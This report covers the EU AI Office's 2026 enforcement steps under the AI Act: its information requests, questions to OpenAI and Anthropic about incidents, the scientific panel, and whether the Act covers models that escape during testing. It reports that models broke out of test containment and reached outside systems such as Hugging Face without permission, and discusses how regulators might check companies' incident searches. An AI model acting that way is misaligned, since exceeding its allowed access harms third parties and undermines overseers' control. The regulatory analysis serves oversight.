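| By 31 July | OpenAI and Anthropic brief the Commission on their incidents | Commission officials, unit not named |
| 24 August | First requests for information | AI Office |
| 9 October | Special meeting on loss of control | Virkkunen and the scientific panel |
| 6 November | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents | AI Office, with questions from panel members |
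| 9 November | Virkkunen says the main companies have answered the August requests | AI Office, which is analysing the answers |
| 23 November | Discussion of the panel's first projects | AI Office and the panel |

Contractors don't appear in any public account of these steps. They may still have helped, since their contracts include briefing the Office on incidents.

### What the Office asked in August

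The August requests fell into two sets, according to an article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' briefings. One set went to developers of advanced models and covered safety, security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the Office about compliance. These companies had to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright law.

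The Commission has not named the recipients. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of, so the Office was asking about containment in general well before it asked about particular incidents.

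In November, Virkkunen said that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, as reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires adversarial testing but doesn't say outsiders must do it. The expectation of independent evaluators comes mainly from the code of practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code and would find it hard to object, but Meta, which hasn't, could argue that its own staff are enough.

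Mondaq dates the AI Office's first requests for information to 29 August, a Saturday. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates them to Monday 24 August. His date is more reliable because he works with companies that deal directly with the Office, though some letters may have gone out later that week. According to his *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

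Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, a company cannot be fined for leaving a simple request unanswered, but it can be fined for a false or misleading answer. To compel a reply under those laws, the Commission adopts a formal decision.

Mondaq describes the same two forms for the AI systems that the Office supervises. But Article 91 makes no such distinction for models, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request. Although the August letters were simple in form, a provider that ignored one would have risked a fine. Fining a company for ignoring a letter with "simple" in the title would also have been risky for the Commission, so a formal decision would have been the safer next step.

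It apparently didn't need one for the safety questions. By 9 November, 77 days after the first letters, all the main companies had replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Virkkunen didn't say whether the 30 or so companies asked about copyright had also replied.

### Who received a letter, and who read the answers

Companies that talked to the Office were less likely to receive a formal request. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said in September that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some of them. The copyright letters also went to companies that had stayed out of informal talks. This gives companies a good reason to cooperate, but it may leave the Office with the least formal documentation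 on the companies it knows best.

She later gave a slightly different account, saying in Lisbon in November that the August request had gone to all the main AI companies. Both statements could be true if the companies left out were smaller ones, but nobody outside the Commission can check without a list of recipients.

The Commission has not said which staff wrote the requests or are reading the answers. The safety answers would naturally go to the AI Safety unit and the copyright answers to Regulation and Compliance, though both need technical help. A lawyer can see whether a training summary exists and covers the required headings. A specialist could check whether it omits an important source by testing whether the model reproduces passages from, say, a newspaper archive that the summary doesn't mention. Even a match wouldn't prove an omission, because the model may have learned the passage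 from a copy elsewhere on the web.

Reading the answers is manageable. Suppose ten providers answered the safety questions and each answer takes two person-weeks to assess, while each of 30 copyright answers takes two person-days. The total is 32 person-weeks, or about one specialist-year if a year has 30 working weeks, as assumed earlier. Eight people could finish in a month if they did nothing else. Follow-up questions would take longer, especially where an answer is accurate but vague.

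### How providers experienced the requests

Most of the public evidence on this comes from Mätzler. He found the Office very cooperative before August, while providers were still preparing for enforcement. The August questions were more demanding than their title suggested, in his account. He concluded that the Office now expects a provider to have done several things already:

- checked whether its model counts as general-purpose and whether it poses systemic risk
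- written the required documentation
- appointed a representative, if it needs one
- signed the code of practice or found another way to comply with the code's three chapters

Mätzler also says the Office was well prepared. Because he advises the companies, his praise is better evidence that the questions were well prepared than anything the Commission could say about itself. But his firm sells compliance services and benefits if providers think the requests are difficult, so his account warrants some caution. It is also weak evidence of how the largest developers, which have their own legal and safety teams, found the work.

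### From the summer's incidents to formal questions

In tests during 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the systems of outside organisations without permission. Both companies told the Commission before they made the incidents public, according to officials quoted by The Indian Express on 31 July. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". The Commission sent specific questions 14 weeks later.

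Until then, the Office had relied largely on documents the companies volunteered, which it judged insufficient, according to Constantin's summary of a Euronews report. On 9 October, Virkkunen met the panel in a special session. The European Commission lists its subjects as incidents of loss of control, the monitorability of models and recursive self-improvement. Monitorability is how well people can tell what a model is doing, for example by reading the reasoning it writes down. Recursive self-improvement means using AI systems to build better AI systems, which are then used to build still better ones.

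At that meeting, Virkkunen also mentioned incidents involving Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that test models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission hasn't explained why only OpenAI and Anthropic later received questions about incidents. The Office's own contractors will run tests similar to those of the independent organisations, so the Office should ask them the same questions about containment that it asks the companies.

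On 9 November, Virkkunen told four Portuguese journalists that the Office had sent both companies specific questions about the incidents the previous Friday, 6 November. ECO and Diário de Notícias both had reporters in the room, and their accounts agree on this. Several articles in mid-October, drawing on Euronews and a speech Virkkunen gave in Dublin on 14 October, had reported that the Office had already questioned both companies about the incidents. But in that speech she named no companies, and the requests she described concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as in August. The Office may have sent another letter in October, but the earlier articles probably confused the August requests with the incident inquiry.

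The European Commission says that, after the October meeting, panel members contributed questions to the requests about loss of control. Punto Informatico credits the panel's advice for the requests on security, evaluation and monitoring, but those went out more than six weeks before the meeting.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer

The Commission's own summary, Virkkunen's remarks in Lisbon and a spokesperson's comments reported by Uuk together give these questions:

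- In which cases did models breach containment, and which models were they?
- Did the incidents affect the EU?
- What has the company since changed in its risk assessment, safety and security?
- What does it know about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor?

The last question matches an item on the agenda of 9 October, so it may have come from the panel. The Commission hasn't said which questions came from the panel, which members wrote them, or whether the letters were simple requests or formal decisions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted in October that the form of the requests to the two companies was not public.

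Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Office still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A company could therefore omit incidents even if it answered honestly.

Random checks are of little use for verifying such an answer when incidents are as rare as those Anthropic found in its own search. The company reviewed more than 140,000 evaluation runs and found three incidents, according to Hardwareluxx. If the Office asked for the logs of 1,000 runs chosen at random, it would have only about a 2% chance of seeing at least one of the three. It would need about 88,000 runs for a 95% chance.

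Specialists would do better to examine how the company searched. They could ask which logs it kept, whether the search covered training runs and everyday internal use as well as evaluations, and how the company decided which runs to read closely. They could also ask it to repeat the search on a set of logs with some known escapes mixed in. If the search misses four out of ten of those escapes, the company's total is probably too low. The Office would need people who have worked with such logs to write these questions.

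Some coverage called the inquiry an investigation, but Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that requests for information always come first and that investigations are also possible. She said several American states are already investigating. If they share their findings, the Office could compare them with the companies' answers.

### The panel's meeting on 23 November

On the morning of 23 November, Office staff briefed panel members on the first enforcement actions and on the priorities that need scientific advice. In the afternoon, members discussed what their first projects should cover in five areas:

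- evaluations
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control

The list matches the six lots of the Office's safety tender, except that two lots are merged and evaluation covers more than agents. Members could therefore review contractors' methods, as long as the Office excludes members whose organisations hold the contracts. The European Commission's account mentions no deadlines or finished work, and it doesn't say whether members had seen the companies' answers. The questions had gone out only 17 days earlier, so the companies may not have answered yet.

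A week earlier, on 16 November, Office staff presented some of their own technical work to the Advisory Forum, giving an overview of model capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to Uuk. The AI Board heard a similar overview two days later. These presentations are among the few visible results of the technical staff's work during the period. Uuk's summary of the Board meeting doesn't mention a consultation on evaluating a model. The Office must consult the Board before it can start such an evaluation.

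### Does the Act cover a model that escapes before release?

The inquiry may depend on whether the Act applies to a model that escapes during pre-release testing. Lawyers cited by Constantin say the research exemption places such tests outside the Act. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes unreleased research models and prototypes, and Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before release, except testing in real-world conditions.

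A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as with Hugging Face.

This has some appeal, because laboratory tests are exempt on the grounds that they stay in the laboratory, but it is harder to support from the text of the Act. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and a model that ends up on someone's server without their consent hasn't been supplied to anyone. The exception for real-world testing doesn't fit well either, since the Act defines such testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and a provider would say it planned no such test.

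The lawyers therefore seem to have the better argument if the model had never been released in any form. The Commission's position is much stronger if the model was already on sale when it escaped, because both exclusions apply only before release. Which situation applies depends on technical facts.

| Fact to establish | Evidence to request | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Was the model already on the EU market? | Release dates and exact version numbers | The exclusions apply only before release |
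| If not, was it a new version of a released model? | Training records | The Commission's guidelines treat later versions from the same main training run as one model |
| Was the company testing the model or using it? | Test plan, internal approvals, use of the results | Ordinary work with an unreleased model is harder to describe as research |
| What did it reach in the EU? | Network logs, server locations, affected accounts | The official's argument depends on an effect on the EU market |
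| When did it happen? | Timestamps | The Commission had no power to fine model providers before 2 August 2026 |

The second row could cause the most argument. Suppose a company releases a model in May and trains it further in June to improve its performance on long tasks. If the June version escapes in July, the company may call it an unreleased prototype. Under the guidelines, the Office could call it a later version of the May model, which the Act already covers. Training records would show whether the June version started from the May model's weights or came from a separate training run. But the guidelines only give the Commission's interpretation, and the Court of Justice could disagree.

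A single incident may also involve more than one model. The agent that entered Hugging Face ran on two OpenAI models, according to Soares. If only one was on the market, the Office would need logs showing which model took each step.

The issue in the last row could limit any fine. Hardwareluxx dates the start of the Hugging Face incident to 9 July, more than three weeks before the Commission could impose fines on 2 August. The duty to manage systemic risks already applied, but OpenAI could argue that the penalties did not yet apply. A case based on weak containment that continued after 2 August would avoid this problem. Answers to the question about what the companies have changed since the incidents would help the Office build such a case.

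The companies can answer the November questions without accepting the Commission's view of the law. Their signatures on the code of practice don't extend the Act to models it excludes, but either company would find it awkward to argue that its promises on safety and incident reporting don't apply inside its own laboratory.

### Early action or more dialogue

Days before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups, including SaferAI, wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and to Virkkunen. They asked the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve", according to Soares, and argued that the system's credibility depended on penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI said that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She suggested starting with cyber risk but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of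 control just because there had been no visible warning. A Commission official told Soares that the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

Before August, the Commission had to rely on dialogue to get access to models, and the companies decided when to grant it. In May, OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic agreed to share Mythos in June, The Next Web reports.

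The incidents give each side some support. Both companies warned the Commission before the public knew, which they might not have done if every conversation had led straight to a formal case. But their voluntary documents were not enough, and the Office learned of other incidents from the news. It also waited until November to send specific written questions, although it could have done so from 2 August. Its August letters asked about containment only in general terms, although it could have added a page on the incidents it already knew about.

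It would have been unreasonable to expect a fine by November. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. American pressure may also encourage caution. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google in July under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, according to Soares. There is no public evidence that such pressure has affected the Office's decisions on AI models.

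A model evaluation is a fairer measure of early action because it doesn't require the Office to find that a provider broke the rules. To start an evaluation by 2 February 2027, when Touzet's six months end, the Office would have to finish analysing the August answers, identify the questions they leave unanswered and consult the Board, probably in writing.

In November, the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published a second letter, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they asked EU leaders to ensure that the Commission follows up its requests with every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what providers declare about training compute and test results, because the strictest duties depend largely on those declarations.

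Nicolas Moës, the panel's vice-chair, is chief executive of The Future Society, which has publicly called for the Commission to escalate its enforcement. If he advised on OpenAI's or Anthropic's case, the company could cite the letter to question his impartiality. The Commission can avoid this by giving the work to other panel members.
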